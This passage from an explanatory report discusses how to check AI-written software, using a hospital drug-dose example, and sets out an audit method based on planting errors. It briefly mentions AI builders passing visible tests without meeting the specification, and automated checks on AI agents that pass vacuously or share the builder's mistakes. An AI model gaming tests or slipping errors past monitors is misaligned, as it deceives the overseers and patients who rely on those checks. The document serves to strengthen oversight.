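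Running each test on a program known to be correct helps, but a company building something new won't have one. It can instead let the builder dispute a test and have a person compare the test with the specification. That person shouldn't settle the dispute by counting how many models agree. *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (2026) describes a test suite in which an audit found 28 defects. In one case, four AI-written solutions agreed on an answer that differed from the reference, and the reference was right. The solutions and the reference had used different conventions for the area of a polygon with crossing edges.

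### Four kinds of checker

| Checker of drug doses | Good at catching | Likely to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Another model | Many kinds of copying error, in every letter | Words that both models misread |
| A person | A dose that makes no sense for this patient | Rare errors among thousands of correct entries |
| A fixed-rule analyser | Every dose above a stated maximum | A wrong dose within the permitted range |
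| A proof | Every case in which converting units would change the amount | Anything outside the proved property |

Ghanem prefers fixed rules and proofs wherever they exist, because they don't depend on what a model has learned. A rule that rejects doses above 20 mg works the same way whether the handwriting is good or bad. But such rules miss errors that don't violate them. If the software reads 8 mg as 5 mg, the rule won't catch the mistake, because 5 mg is below the limit.

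People probably make different mistakes than models do, but they may start to make the same ones once they rely on a model's answers. Ghanem cites an experiment by Perry and colleagues in which people with an AI assistant wrote less secure code than people without one, and were more likely to believe it was secure. Ghanem recommends that reviewers judge a case before they see the model's answer, and that they regularly do the whole task unaided to keep the skill they need for checking.

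A proof covers only the stated property. kirancodes.me's *who watches the watchers* describes a compression program with a proof that decompressing a compressed file under a gigabyte always returns the original. An AI agent ran the program more than 105 million times with inputs meant to break it. It found no memory errors in the proved code, but it found one in the underlying software, which the proof had assumed to be correct. It also found a flaw that could stop the program from working. jmason.ie (2026) quotes a passage that attributes this flaw to "a missing specification".

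### Who decides whether the specification is right

Suppose the hospital's specification allows up to 20 mg of a drug, and nobody remembered that children should have no more than 5 mg. A doctor writes a letter prescribing 15 mg for a child. The fixed-rule analyser approves the dose. A proof correctly shows that the software never exceeds 20 mg. A second model compares the entry with the letter and the specification, and approves it as well. A pharmacist may object, but only by using knowledge that the specification leaves out.

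Mathematicians have the same difficulty with computer-checked proofs. In November 2025 Aristotle, an AI system from the company Harmonic, correctly proved a version of a problem posed by Paul Erdős. But Erdős had left out a key condition when stating the problem, and without it the problem followed from a known result, as the mathematician Terence Tao explains in Mindplex's *Harmonic’s AI Aristotle claims solution to historic math puzzle*. When Nguyễn (2025) asked in *Erdos 124 AI Solution* whether the result was a big deal, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard replied that someone who knew the problem should first confirm that the formal statement was right.

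Errors of this kind may also affect software that protects people's data. Symbolic Software (2026) reported three bugs in a cryptographic library that its maker, Cryspen, had described as verified. Two of them were in the mathematical specification. The companies were in a public dispute at the time, and this is Symbolic Software's account.

Sion and April distinguish four gaps between what people need and what they get, which the sepsis alarm can illustrate:

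- The requirement gap separates the hospital's need from the specification, which said nothing about timing.
- The conformance gap separates the specification from the alarm.
- The evaluation gap separates the specification from the tests that the builder can see, which it may pass without meeting the rest.
- The model gap separates the assumptions about the wards from the wards themselves.

Verification can close only the conformance gap. Keeping some tests secret from the builder addresses the evaluation gap. To address the other two gaps, someone has to decide what the hospital needs and find out what happens on its wards.

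Models can help by pointing out unclear requirements. The checkers that started from the specification raised at least one open question in 91% of runs, such as whether a search should ignore capitalization in every alphabet. None asked whether an administrator may read everyone's documents, even though the researchers used that question as their main example. Shared mistakes can also help. Ron and colleagues traced the faults in their 48 missile-interceptor programs to a few weaknesses in the specification, and suggest using such faults to find wording that needs revision.

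Ghanem argues that the decision belongs to whoever the system is for. The hospital has to weigh a model's suggestions against its patients' needs and answer for the result, and the company that sells the software shouldn't do this on its behalf. This holds even though the hospital won't know best about every dose, and a model may well suggest the children's limit before any doctor thinks of it. Ghanem would give the job to a named person outside the team that builds or runs the models. Sion and April propose that, before anyone writes code, this person approve a list of what the checker must demonstrate, with unanswered questions marked. They did not use such lists in their experiment, so it is unclear how well people would spot what a list leaves out.

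### Auditing the check

The hospital can find out what its checker misses by planting errors, as in the earlier calculation of the coincident-failure ratio. A full audit has six steps, most of which follow Ghanem's method:

1. List the types of error that matter, and plant some of each in randomly chosen cases. Record the right answer at the time, without looking at how the check works.
2. Hide the planted errors among normal cases, in the same format and at unannounced times. Include correct entries that look unusual, such as "500 micrograms" where the letter has "0.5 mg".
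3. Record the misses and false alarms separately for each type.
4. Find a sample of the builder's own errors without relying on the checker, and compare its misses on those with its misses on planted errors of the same type.
5. Improve the check, then test it with new kinds of planted error.
6. Repeat the audit whenever the builder or the checker gets a new model, and after changes to their instructions or tools.

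The unusual but correct entries in step 2 keep a checker from scoring well by rejecting everything unfamiliar. Zhong and colleagues included valid alternative programs for this reason, and found that all four agents' checks rejected some valid programs.

Suppose the hospital plants 300 wrong doses to test its AI checker, and doctors reviewing 1,400 other letters find 140 errors that the software itself made.

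| Type of error | Planted errors missed | Software's own errors missed | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong number | 8 of 100 | 5 of 60 | 1.0 |
| Wrong unit | 10 of 100 | 4 of 40 | 1.0 |
| Wrong timing | 12 of 100 | 24 of 40 | 5.0 |
| All | 30 of 300 | 33 of 140 | 2.4 |

From the overall ratio of 2.4, the hospital can tell that the checker shares some of the software's mistakes, but not which ones. The breakdown by error type suggests that they involve timing, where the 95% interval for the ratio runs from about 2.8 to 9. For the other two types it runs from about 0.3 to 3, so the hospital can't yet rule out a weaker link there. Perhaps both models misread the same abbreviation for "weekly", while most of the planted errors happened to be in letters that spelled the word out.

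Patients take methotrexate, an arthritis drug, once a week, and taking it daily can kill them. A hospital could add a fixed rule that blocks daily doses of any drug on a list of weekly drugs. That rule would protect these patients better than a second AI checker, which might misread the same abbreviation as the first.

The new planted errors in step 5 matter because a check can become good at catching only the old ones. *Bounded Loops* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) audited a catalogue of automatic checks on the work of AI agents and found 47 that could pass when there was nothing to check, all in code that had already passed review. One was meant to catch invented legal citations, but it searched only for citations to law reports on its list, so it never examined an invented case cited to an invented report.

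After repairing the checks, the researchers planted 209 faults of the same kinds as before, and the checks caught all of them. When they then planted a new kind of fault, the unchanged checks missed 23.3%. The hospital should likewise keep its planted errors secret and replace them regularly, particularly if anyone uses the results to adjust the checker.

When the checker's supplier updates its model, repeating only half of the audit can also mislead the hospital. Suppose the hospital repeats only the test with planted errors, and misses fall from 30 to 15 in 300. The update looks like a clear improvement, but if the new model still misreads the abbreviation for "weekly", it will keep approving the software's most dangerous mistakes.
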